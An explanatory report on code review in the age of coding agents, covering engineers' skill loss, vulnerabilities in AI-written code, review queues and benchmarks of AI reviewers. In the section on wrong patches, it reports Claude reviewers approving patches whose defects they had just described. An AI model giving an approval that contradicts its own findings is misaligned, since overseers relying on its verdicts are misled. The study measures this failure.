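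Several engineers explained how the skill of reviewing code gets lost. Someone who spends an afternoon tracking down a bug reads a lot of unrelated code and learns how the system fits together. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so the engineer fixes the bug but learns much less, and is then slightly worse at reviewing the next change an agent makes to that part of the system.

A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something from a very talented junior colleague, and that it took experience and judgement to see why it was a problem. McIntosh and colleagues found a link between reviewers' expertise and later defects, which makes such stories more believable, though they studied code written by people.

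Others were relaxed about losing skills. One said they were certainly losing them but could get them back if needed, and another doubted that programming would ever require them again. Most programmers similarly stopped managing a computer's memory by hand when newer languages did it for them. But those languages manage memory by fixed rules, and programmers rarely have to check the result. More than half of the engineers surveyed said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to Claude, so by their own account most of it still needed someone who could judge the result.

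These reports are evidence that engineers feared losing skills, not that they had lost them. The engineers didn't answer anonymously, and those with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply. Developers can also misjudge their own abilities. But staff at a company that sells coding agents had little reason to exaggerate how much those agents harm their skills.

The risk is probably greater for people early in their careers. A senior engineer told Anthropic that they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, and that they had learned this by doing the work "the hard way". Someone who starts out with agents has to develop that judgement differently. Code review used to help, because newcomers got explanations from people who knew the system. Some senior engineers at Anthropic said junior colleagues now brought them fewer questions, although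 one thought the juniors were getting better answers from Claude and learning faster.

Some engineers now occasionally solve problems by hand to stay sharp, even when they know Claude could do it. The experiment with Trio suggests that asking for explanations while the agent works is a habit that takes less effort. Neither study had participants return months later to review unfamiliar code, so it is unknown how well these habits preserve the ability to find faults.

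## Do human reviewers catch security flaws in AI-written code?

An ordinary bug eventually causes trouble for a user, but a page that exposes other customers' invoices can run for years without a complaint. Vulnerabilities are therefore harder to find and count than most errors.

The number of vulnerabilities that reach users depends on how many the code contains and how many people find before release. If 10 of every 100 changes contain a vulnerability and reviewers find half, 5 get through. If AI raises the 10 to 20, but reviewers become more suspicious and find three quarters, 5 still get through. Researchers have often measured how many vulnerabilities AI-written code contains, but rarely how many of them people find.

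### How often does AI-written code contain vulnerabilities?

In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave an early version of GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios in which it could easily introduce security flaws. About 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. Other researchers repeated part of the test in 2023 and found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

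Newer tests by Veracode, a company that sells security-testing tools, show much less progress. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that the more than 100 models the company has tested wrote secure code for 56% of tasks on average, almost the same as a year earlier. Nearly all the code compiled. In the July 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 68%, while six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%.

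The 44% failure rate applies to the tasks Veracode chose, which require a secure solution, and not to AI-written code in general. Plenty of everyday code, such as a function that sorts a list, gives the programmer little chance to create a vulnerability. The average pass rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Models passed 63% of the tasks in Python but only 30% in Java. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives a pass rate of 15% for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. A test with fewer cross-site scripting tasks would have produced a higher average.

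Veracode's claim that larger models are no safer is harder to assess. Veracode reports average pass rates of 53% for large models and 51% for both medium and small ones. All three are below the overall average of 56%, which is impossible if all four figures cover the same tests.

Veracode tested the models on their own, without telling them to pay attention to security. A coding agent can read the rest of the project, follow its security rules and run a scanner before anyone sees the code, so the code Veracode tested is closer to a first draft than to what developers submit. The results also don't show whether people would do better, because the company reports no results for programmers on the same tasks.

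The tests cover only four categories of vulnerability. In the 2025 edition these were SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and log injection, in which an attacker plants false entries in a program's records. None of these categories includes missing permission checks, so a model could score 100% and still omit a permission check.

### AI-written C++ at Google

The best recent evidence comparing AI-written code with human-written code comes from Google. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) followed code that the company's engineers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. Google's tools record which characters came from AI as engineers work, so the researchers didn't have to guess which code was AI-written. They counted faults, some of which can cause vulnerabilities, but did not count vulnerabilities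 themselves.

Static analysis gave 6% fewer warnings about correctness and safety per thousand lines for AI-written C++ than for human-written C++. Warnings about lifetime and ownership mistakes, which include using memory after the program has released it, were 29% less common in the AI-written code. These mistakes are a classic source of vulnerabilities in C++. But warnings about mistakes with numbers and conversions, which can also lead to vulnerabilities, were 25% more common.

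Sanitizers, which check a running program for memory errors and similar faults, seem to give the opposite result. They reported problems about 1.3 times as often for AI-generated changes as for human-written ones. But this figure is per change, and the AI-generated changes were longer, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33. Longer changes have more room for mistakes, so AI-written code could have caused fewer of these problems per line.

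The size of AI-generated changes also makes the review figures harder to interpret. Compared with human-written changes, they drew 1.92 times as many comment threads that the author had to resolve before submitting, and 1.39 times as many comments overall. Reviewers clearly spent effort on them, but may have raised fewer objections per line.

Engineers reverted AI-generated changes at about 0.9 times the rate for human-written ones. Tran and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers and automatic checks catch fatal errors. That is plausible for crashes, which people notice, but engineers don't revert a change because of a vulnerability they don't know about.

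The Google and Veracode results can both be right. Veracode tested code as models wrote it, while Google's static analysis covered code that engineers had edited and reviewed. Google also has more automatic checks than most companies, so its results may be better than a small team could expect. Neither study shows whether AI-written code in general contains more vulnerabilities than human-written code.

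### What reviewers missed before AI

In a study published in 2013, long before AI assistants, researchers hired 30 developers to look for vulnerabilities in a small web application. It contained seven known vulnerabilities of three well-documented types, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. No developer found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist, so some may have done better partly because they were more willing to report a problem.

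These developers knew they were looking for vulnerabilities, but reviewers usually focus on other things. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, cites a finding that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned possible security flaws. As with ordinary defects, that small share doesn't show how many flaws reviewers missed.

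An experiment the following year suggests that attention is a large part of the problem. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review code containing vulnerabilities. Most had at least three years of professional experience, and about two thirds reviewed code every day. Those told to look for security issues were eight times as likely to find the vulnerabilities as those given no special instructions.

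Some reviewers also got a security checklist, but this brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the code under review. A project could therefore get much of the benefit by asking reviewers to check security when a change affects logins, payments or personal data. Reviewers might stop noticing the request if it appeared on every pull request.

The two vulnerabilities in that experiment, an outdated encryption method and an error message that revealed sensitive information, were visible in the code. Telling reviewers to look for security issues may help less when the vulnerability comes from code that is missing.

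### Why reviewers miss a missing check

The earlier experiment by Braz and colleagues shows that a missing check can be much harder to notice. They asked 146 people, mostly developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. Each person reviewed one of two nearly identical versions of the code, each with a different vulnerability.

In one version, the program put text from the user directly into a database query, which allows SQL injection. In the other, employees could buy extra days of holiday, and the program multiplied the number of days by a price:

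```
cost = days_to_buy * price_per_day
```

The multiplication is correct, but the program never checks that the number of days is positive, so an employee who enters a purchase of minus five days is paid instead of charged.

Both programs used the user's input without proper safeguards, and the researchers considered both flaws easy to fix. But reviewers found the SQL injection much more often. Programmers learn from textbooks that a query built from a user's text is dangerous, so they can recognize the risk from the line itself. The other flaw was in a multiplication, which doesn't suggest an attack, so reviewers had to think about what would happen if someone entered a negative number.

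The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Some who had missed it now found it, but 60 of the 146 never did. Not thinking about security doesn't fully explain why those 60 missed it. They may not have known what to look for, or may have given up too soon.

Missing permission checks, like the one on the invoice page, are at least as hard to spot. A reviewer can work out from general knowledge that nobody should be able to buy a negative number of days, but not who should be allowed to see which invoice.

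AI assistants also sometimes invent the name of a software package, a bundle of ready-made code that a program downloads. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* describes how an attacker could register an invented name and fill the package with malicious code. A reviewer can't see this vulnerability in the project's code, because the line that loads the package looks like any other. They would have to look up the package and notice that a supposedly well-known tool was published only recently.

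Static analysis applies the same checks to the last file as to the first, but the flaws it detects are often the ones that reviewers also find most easily. The two scanners found none of the 30 access-control faults described earlier, so they would have been little help to a reviewer who had missed them.

Scanners can still save reviewers work. If one reliably catches SQL injection, the reviewer can spend more time checking access permissions. In a 2011 comparison of ways to find flaws in web applications, Finifter found that manual review was more effective than tools that attack a running application from outside, but each did better on different kinds of vulnerability. Those tools weren't static analysers, but the case for combining manual review with static analysis is much the same.

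A team can also structure its code so that a scanner can detect some missing checks. For example, it could require all code that fetches a customer's records to use one shared function, which always checks who owns them. A scanner can then flag any page that queries the database directly. Somebody still has to think of the rule, but reviewers don't have to remember it every time.

### No detection rate for today's agents

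No published experiment appears to have measured what share of vulnerabilities human reviewers find in code written by the coding agents of 2026. Braz and colleagues ran their experiments before most developers used AI, and the holiday program was fewer than 150 lines long. Nobody can say with much confidence whether reviewers find a larger or smaller share than they did in human-written code.

Studies that do involve AI measure something related, such as how secure people's code is when they use an assistant, which security fix they prefer, or which changes maintainers accept.

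### Less secure code and more confidence

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, with an AI assistant available to only some of them (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022). Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. This matters for oversight because developers who feel sure of their code have little reason to check it again or ask for help.

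The experiment's AI assistant used Codex, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT and has little in common with the company's current agent of the same name. Today's models are much more capable, so the experiment is poor evidence about how secure people's code is now.

Other experiments from the same period found smaller or different effects. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that in an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, people writing C produced only 10% more security bugs with AI help. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan later found that people using Copilot wrote more secure code on a harder problem, with no difference on an easier one. The 2023 test that found fewer insecure suggestions from Copilot had no human participants, so it can't show whether people became better at judging its code. None of these experiments used a modern agent.

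False confidence could outlast the weaknesses of those early models, and a 2024 survey suggests it may be a bigger problem for beginners. In *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025) asked 105 people to rate their ability to write secure code with and without AI. Overall, 20% rated themselves higher with AI and 24% lower. None of the students considered themselves advanced without AI, but 23% did with it. Among people with more than ten years' experience, 70% considered themselves advanced without AI and 10% with it.

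The most experienced group was small, perhaps only about ten people, so its exact percentages mean little. It is also unclear what people were rating. A senior developer who chose a lower level may have meant that the AI's code was less secure than their own, not that they became less skilled when using it. Still, the researchers suggest that beginners may overestimate themselves because they know less about what can go wrong, which fits the overconfidence Perry and colleagues found.

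Among respondents, 44% said they spent more time on security reviews of AI-written code than of their own, and 61% said they were more cautious about releasing it. About half weren't professional programmers, and the survey took place before coding agents were common.

### Choosing between two security patches

Reviewers increasingly have to judge AI-written fixes for security vulnerabilities. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters who people think wrote the fix. They recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals, and kept 93 responses after excluding people who hadn't consented to the use of their data or had failed too many attention checks.

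Participants saw four real vulnerabilities from open-source Java programs. For each, they read two patches (small changes that fix a problem) and chose the better one. The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them choose again. In fact, both patches in each pair came from AI models, one from GPT-4o and the other from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

When participants heard that an AI had written the patch they had chosen, they switched to the other one 17.2% of the time, compared with 6.5% when they heard that a person had written it. Some admitted that they trusted people more. But participants usually kept their choice either way, and in more than 70% of their explanations for the final decision, they didn't comment on who had written the patch.

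The experiment measured which patches people preferred, not whether they could detect flaws. The researchers had checked that every patch fixed its vulnerability without breaking anything else, so nobody could avoid a bad patch by switching. In real work, preferring human-written patches would improve security only if those patches were better.

Iannone and colleagues revealed the supposed author after people had already chosen, then immediately asked them to reconsider. This draws far more attention to the author than a label that reviewers see from the start. That may explain why their study found this bias when, in the experiments described earlier, labels made no detectable difference to whether people accepted code.

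The whole difference came from the students. Professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases when told that an AI had written their choice, and in 2 of 28 when told that a person had. With only 14 professionals, a bias as strong as the students' could easily have gone unnoticed, so this result doesn't show that professionals have no bias.

Security came up in 49% of the students' explanations for their first choice but only 27% of the professionals', who more often mentioned good coding practice. Everyone knew that both patches had passed the relevant tests, and the researchers suggest that professionals may have taken this to mean that the vulnerability was gone. That was true of these patches, but if professionals treat passing tests the same way at work, they could approve a patch that blocks the attack in the test but not a similar one.

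Some participants also saw problems that probably weren't there. One rejected a patch because its filter "can probably be bypassed", although the researchers had judged that it worked. Rejecting a sound patch is usually a smaller mistake than accepting a bad one, but the original vulnerability stays open while people argue over the patch.

### Why do maintainers reject agents' security changes?

Outside the laboratory, maintainers seem much harder on agents' security work than on people's. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests in the same collection of agent-authored requests that Duma and colleagues used. Maintainers merged 61.5% of the ones they had either merged or closed, compared with 79.2% of people's security-related requests.

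A request counts as "security-related" here if it was about security, such as a fix for a known vulnerability or a new login feature, whether or not it contained a vulnerability itself. Siddiq and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that reviewers apply extra scrutiny when an agent changes security-sensitive code. It could also mean that agents' changes were worse, but much of the gap may have little to do with either explanation.

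The first problem is that the two percentages cover different sets of projects. The 61.5% for agents covers all 520 repositories where they made security-related requests, while the human-authored requests come from 198 of those repositories. The gap might be smaller or larger if both figures came from the same 198.

Agents also differ enormously from one another. The last two columns of this table are rough estimates, calculated from the number of requests by each agent and the share that concerned security:

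| Agent | Security requests merged | Other requests merged | Share of all agents' security requests | Share of all agents' other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | 22% | 67% |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | 6% | 5% |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5% | 1% |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 28% | 14% |
| GitHub Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 38% | 14% |

Maintainers merged a larger share of Codex's security pull requests than of those written by people, so they can't have been rejecting security changes simply because an agent wrote them.

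The table also casts doubt on the claim that security makes maintainers especially wary of agents. Siddiq and colleagues found that maintainers merged 77.3% of agents' non-security pull requests, 15.8 percentage points more than their security requests. For people, the gap was 4.3 points. But Codex, whose requests maintainers nearly always merged, wrote two thirds of the agents' non-security requests and less than a quarter of their security requests. If both groups of requests had come from the mix of agents that wrote the security requests, the merge rate for non-security requests would have been about 64%, leaving a gap of three or four points, about the same as for people.

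The way developers use each agent may explain why Codex did so much better than Copilot. Maintainers give Copilot a task and it opens a pull request by itself, so its failed attempts are public. Developers run Codex directly and can discard a poor result before anyone else sees it. If they do, Codex's high merge rate partly reflects checking they did before opening the pull request.

The researchers tried to account for the size of each request by using the length of its description. Among requests with short or medium descriptions, maintainers merged security changes as often as others. Among those with long descriptions, they merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of others. But description length also depends on the agent. The median description of a security request was 42 words for Codex and 336 for Copilot, so comparing requests by length partly means comparing agents.

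There is some evidence that reviewers pay extra attention to agents' security requests. These received 2.5 comments on average, compared with 1.0 for agents' other requests, and took a median of 3.9 hours to close instead of about 7 minutes. However, they also changed more than three times as many lines on average, so they received fewer comments per line. People's security requests took even longer to close, at a median of 7 hours, so the closing times hardly suggest that maintainers spent unusual amounts of time on agents' security work.

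The study can't show whether agents' changes were worse, because the researchers didn't assess the code's security. Maintainers may close a request because it duplicates another, fails a test or no longer seems worth the effort. Rejecting a request also doesn't always make a project safer. Maintainers merged only 53.9% of agents' vulnerability fixes, and if they rejected a sound fix and nobody wrote another, the vulnerability remains.

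Siddiq and colleagues plan to check whether the changes maintainers merged improved security or introduced new vulnerabilities. If they also check the rejected ones, they could find out whether maintainers were screening out insecure changes or just long ones.

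## Can human review keep up, and can AI reviewers replace it?

Participants in review experiments have time to read the code, but reviewers at work may not have enough. AI has made code much faster to write, while reviewers have no more hours than before, and many companies now use AI to review code as well. How well this works depends on which faults AI reviewers find, especially whether they find the ones people miss.

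### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In April 2026, active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025.

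AI probably caused much of this increase, but perhaps not all. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with use. The study's main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so it's unclear whether AI caused it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

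The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

People commented on more requests than before, even though the share they commented on fell. For every 100 requests the company used to receive, it now received about 310. People commented on roughly 65 of those, up from 39, but about 99 had no human review at all, up from 11. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

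### What reverts miss

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable for crashes and other obvious faults.

As at Google, however, the revert rate leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. Engineers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, especially when later code depends on the old change. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the researchers estimate that developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They had no records linking fixes to faults, so the extra fixes could have repaired old bugs or new ones.

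The researchers also found that, in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the check misses faults that take longer to appear and fixes by other people.

A steady or falling revert rate can also hide a rise in the number of failures. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but pull requests rose faster, so the revert rate fell. Code that works but is hard to modify may not cause any reverts for years.

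### Much more code, a few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Code completion raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the packaged versions users can install, rose by 30%.

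The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. If code and human work count equally, a single stage looks like this:

```
output = (0.5 × code^-3 + 0.5 × human_work^-3)^(-1/3)
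```

Suppose code and human work both start at 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights would limit how much adding code alone can raise output.

Review is only one of these human stages. People also decide what to build, test it and choose when to release it, and a release can contain more changes than it used to. The 30% therefore doesn't measure how much review slows things down. Faster review might not help users much. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

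Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can relieve bottlenecks that aren't defined by technical or institutional knowledge. Code review depends on both, so it may be one of the harder bottlenecks to remove.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

A review queue can become a problem well before a team runs out of time. Suppose a team can review 60 pull requests in a 40-hour week, or one every 40 minutes. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and some take longer to review than others. The average wait, from submission to the end of the review, is:

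```
wait = 1 / (capacity - arrivals)
```

With 30 requests a week, the wait is 1/30 of a 40-hour week, or 80 minutes. With 50 requests, it is 1/10 of a week, or four hours. Requests have risen by two thirds and the wait has tripled, although the team still has enough time to review everything.

| Requests a week | Average wait | Requests in the queue, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 minutes | 1 |
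| 50 | 4 hours | 5 |
| 55 | 8 hours | 11 |
| 58 | 20 hours | 29 |
| 60 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The wait rises this steeply because reviewers need spare time to clear a sudden batch of requests. With 30 requests a week, they are free half the time and soon catch up. With 58, they are almost never free, so a new batch arrives before they have finished the last one.

Real teams don't follow the formula exactly. Reviewers have other work, and they may skim or stay late when the queue gets long. An agent can also submit ten requests at once, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts.

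To return to an 80-minute wait with 50 requests a week, the team must again be able to review 30 more requests a week than it receives. It could add a third more reviewing time, spend 30 minutes on each request instead of 40, or let 20 of the 50 requests skip human review. Shortening each review is the easiest choice because it needs no budget or announcement, and approval records wouldn't show the change.

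### Read less, shrink the changes or automate

The company in He and colleagues' study combined several approaches but relied mostly on automation. The share of its pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, it also began letting AI review and automatically approve some pull requests.

This shortened the overall delay without making careful review faster. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and that threshold fell in early 2026. For requests that a person commented on, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rush. The company caught up by sending a smaller share of requests to people for careful review.

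Not every organisation has cut back in this way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. They reviewed AI-written requests less often, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. This suggests that a few very productive contributors get less review, perhaps because their colleagues can't keep up.

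Another option is to have agents make smaller changes. *Pomona* (2026) describes an agent at the financial data company Bloomberg that makes small improvements to existing code, each of which a person must review. The team accepted 32 of its 39 pull requests, 28 of them without further commits, and closed 25 of the 39 within four hours. Reviewers approved 25 of the 32 without comment, but we can't tell from the record whether they did so because the changes were good or because they were hurried.

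Splitting a large change in two helps shorten the review queue if the smaller pieces are easier to understand or if a developer discards the parts nobody needs. Otherwise, the team has twice as many requests that each take about half as long to review.

Teams can also ask authors to do more of the work. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 78% of reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers use "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when an author hasn't explained a change, tested it properly or taken responsibility for it. Their respondents looked for a limited scope before spending time on an AI-authored request, along with the evidence and clear ownership mentioned earlier.

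The author could test the invoice page with two customer accounts before submitting and describe what happened. This might take ten minutes, but a reviewer would probably need longer to set up and run the same test.

Practitioners disagree about how much code review to hand over to AI. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* draws on blog posts, articles and Reddit threads in which some writers see human review as the new bottleneck, some think AI can take it over, and some warn that developers will stop understanding their own software. The researchers conclude that AI's effect on software depends on reviewers' expertise and how teams organise review. Their sources include companies selling AI tools and enthusiastic early users, and a language model did much of the sorting, so the study is more useful for showing what practitioners argue than for deciding who is right.

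### What do AI reviewers catch?

AI review could easily shorten the queue if it found the same faults as people. Yang, He and colleagues tested this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), using 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the other half, which someone found later. The AI reviewers could explore each project as it was at the time, and the researchers didn't tell them there was a bug to find.

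The best reviewer used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its top five comments identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Each review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%.

AI reviewers did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of work, and on bugs not visible in the diff. They also did worse on 800 pull requests from two very large private repositories at one company, where the detection rate fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. On this evidence, an open-source score is a poor guide to how well an AI reviewer will do inside a large company.

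Across six leading models, the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in 56.2%. Only about 8% of their steps involved running code. They could also rely too heavily on written explanations of the code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described it as correct. A person could make the same mistake, but one who knew the project might recognise that the description was wrong.

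The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, and the benchmark checked only whether one of them described the known bug. The other comments could have been useful, trivial or wrong.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Teams that let AI approve changes need to know how often it accepts bad ones. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a popular tool for building websites (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*). All the patches had passed the original tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct after running stricter tests and comparing the patches with the official fixes.

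The models rarely rejected correct patches but accepted many wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, accepted 43 wrong patches at low effort and 28 at high effort. No combination of model and effort accepted fewer than 45% of the wrong patches.

Shen and colleagues found that about one in six Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong. If incoming patches were wrong at that rate, review by Opus at high effort would cut the share to about one in eleven accepted patches, which still leaves many errors for other checks to catch.

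Some of the 55 "wrong" patches may have been acceptable, because for 32 of them the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. The report clearly required it in only six cases, and Opus at high effort accepted one of those six. A language model judged what the reports required, and six patches are too few to give a reliable rate.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model also described a defect but approved the patch anyway. A system that reads only the verdict would merge those patches, while a person who reads the comments could still stop them. An AI reviewer may therefore be safer as a source of comments than as an automatic gate. The researchers are developing an agent tool that uses AI review as a gate, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures of AI review.

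### Rules that aren't in the code

Zietsman (2026) ran smaller experiments in March 2026 to find out which bugs AI reviewers miss. Each experiment used five short Python functions, each with one planted bug, and each AI tool reviewed every function five times. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step too early, Claude found all five every time.

The next two experiments used code that was wrong only because it broke a rule specific to its field. In one, Claude never noticed that a function estimated interest rates by a method that bond traders don't use. It raised a different concern and called the code correct. In the other, four AI tools reviewed a function that had swapped the reserve fuel requirements for jet and piston aircraft. Only Google's Gemini found the mistake, and it did so every time. All four missed a bug that broke a rule about medical diagnosis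 codes.

The experiments used very few bugs, chosen to test the idea that AI reviewers miss this kind of mistake, and newer models may know more of the rules. In the second experiment, the functions originally came with descriptions that accidentally gave away the correct rule, so Claude could find a bug by comparing the code with the description. Zietsman had to remove those descriptions to test what Claude knew by itself. A team can do the opposite and write its rules down where the AI reviewer will read them.

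This matters most for rules specific to one company. An AI reviewer might infer that customers should see only their own invoices, because most shops work that way. But unless someone has recorded the rule, it can't tell that an accountant may see the invoices of three subsidiaries but not a fourth.

### Which comments do developers accept?

Benchmarks can't show whether an AI reviewer's comments help at work. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a trial at the appliance maker Beko, where developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. Yang and colleagues write that developers in the trial also reported faulty, unnecessary and irrelevant comments, and that pull requests took longer to close on average.

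The 73.8% resolution rate doesn't measure how many comments were correct, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything, or change the code without fixing the fault. The unresolved 26.2% may include comments that were right about problems nobody had time to fix. To count false comments, somebody has to check each one against the code.

Developers' complaints give a rough idea of what goes wrong with AI review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 54% said AI comments hadn't caught all the important issues, 53% had found them too long or complex, and 39% said there were too many. The AI reviewer had given 28% incorrect feedback because it ignored relevant code or documentation outside the pull request, and 28% found AI feedback difficult or slow to verify. Disproving false comments also leaves reviewers less time for other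 work.

Developers also seem more likely to change their code when a review comment is short and includes a code snippet, and when they asked for the review themselves, according to earlier findings cited in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of 54,713 comments by AI reviewers.

AI comments can also change what a human reviewer looks for. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues than they did without them, but no more serious ones, and saved no time. A list of small problems may have drawn their attention away from the rest of the code.

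### When people and AI miss the same fault

An AI reviewer is most valuable when it finds faults that people miss. Suppose human reviewers miss 40 of 100 faults and the AI reviewer misses 30. If their misses are independent, the AI reviewer will miss 30% of the 40 that people miss, so 12 faults will get past both.

But some faults are harder than others for both people and AI to catch. If the AI reviewer misses 60% of the 40 faults that people miss, 24 get past both, twice as many as if their misses were unrelated. The AI reviewer's overall score is the same in both cases, because it also misses 6 of the 60 faults that people catch, for a total of 30. A company that knew only the two overall scores couldn't tell whether 12 or 24 faults were getting past both reviewers.

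Overlap also makes human review look less useful. If a team already uses the AI reviewer, adding a person reduces missed faults from 30 to 12 when misses are independent, but only to 24 when they overlap this much. People who argue for keeping human review therefore can't rely on shared blind spots alone and need to show that people find something the AI reviewer doesn't.

Yang and colleagues' benchmark provides some evidence that people and AI reviewers tend to miss the same bugs. The best AI reviewer missed 20.4% of the bugs that people caught and 35.8% of those they missed. Together, people and the AI missed 17.9% of all the bugs, whereas they would have missed about 14% if their misses had been independent. The overlap was fairly modest, and combining the two was clearly better than using either alone.

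The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed, so the benchmark doesn't show that human reviewers catch half of all bugs. It also leaves out bugs that nobody ever found. People and AI are most likely to share a blind spot for those bugs, so the true overlap in what they miss could be larger.

Two AI reviewers can make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. In Shen and colleagues' study, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have accepted about 13 of the patches, but both accepted 21. Repeating a review with the same model may add even less than using a second model, since Opus gave the same verdict on all 20 patches that it reviewed twice at high effort.

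A model from another company might have different blind spots, as Gemini did with the fuel rule. But when Yang and colleagues combined three AI reviews of each pull request, a mix of models found slightly fewer bugs than the same model used three times. Zietsman argues that a different model still can't supply a rule that nobody has written down, and recommends tests based on explicit requirements. Such tests caught every planted bug in the experiments, although the tests' author knew where the bugs were.

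### The case for saving people for risky changes

If people can't read everything carefully, they could concentrate on the changes where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 20 of the team's 50 weekly requests are low-risk, such as spelling corrections and changes to internal tools. If only AI checks those, people have 30 left to review and the wait returns to 80 minutes. They could instead spend an hour on each of the 30, up from 40 minutes, and the wait would stay at four hours.

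Skipping human review of low-risk requests could do little harm. Over 50 weeks, 1,000 of these requests would bypass people. Suppose one in 200 contains a serious fault, and the AI reviewer misses 30% of those faults. It would then miss 1.5 of the five serious faults each year. With the strong overlap in misses from the earlier example, people would catch only a fifth of what the AI reviewer misses. They would spend about 670 hours a year reviewing these requests and catch one more serious fault roughly every three years. If misses were independent, they would catch nearly one a year. Either way, many teams could use the 670 hours better, such as by testing who can open which customer's data.

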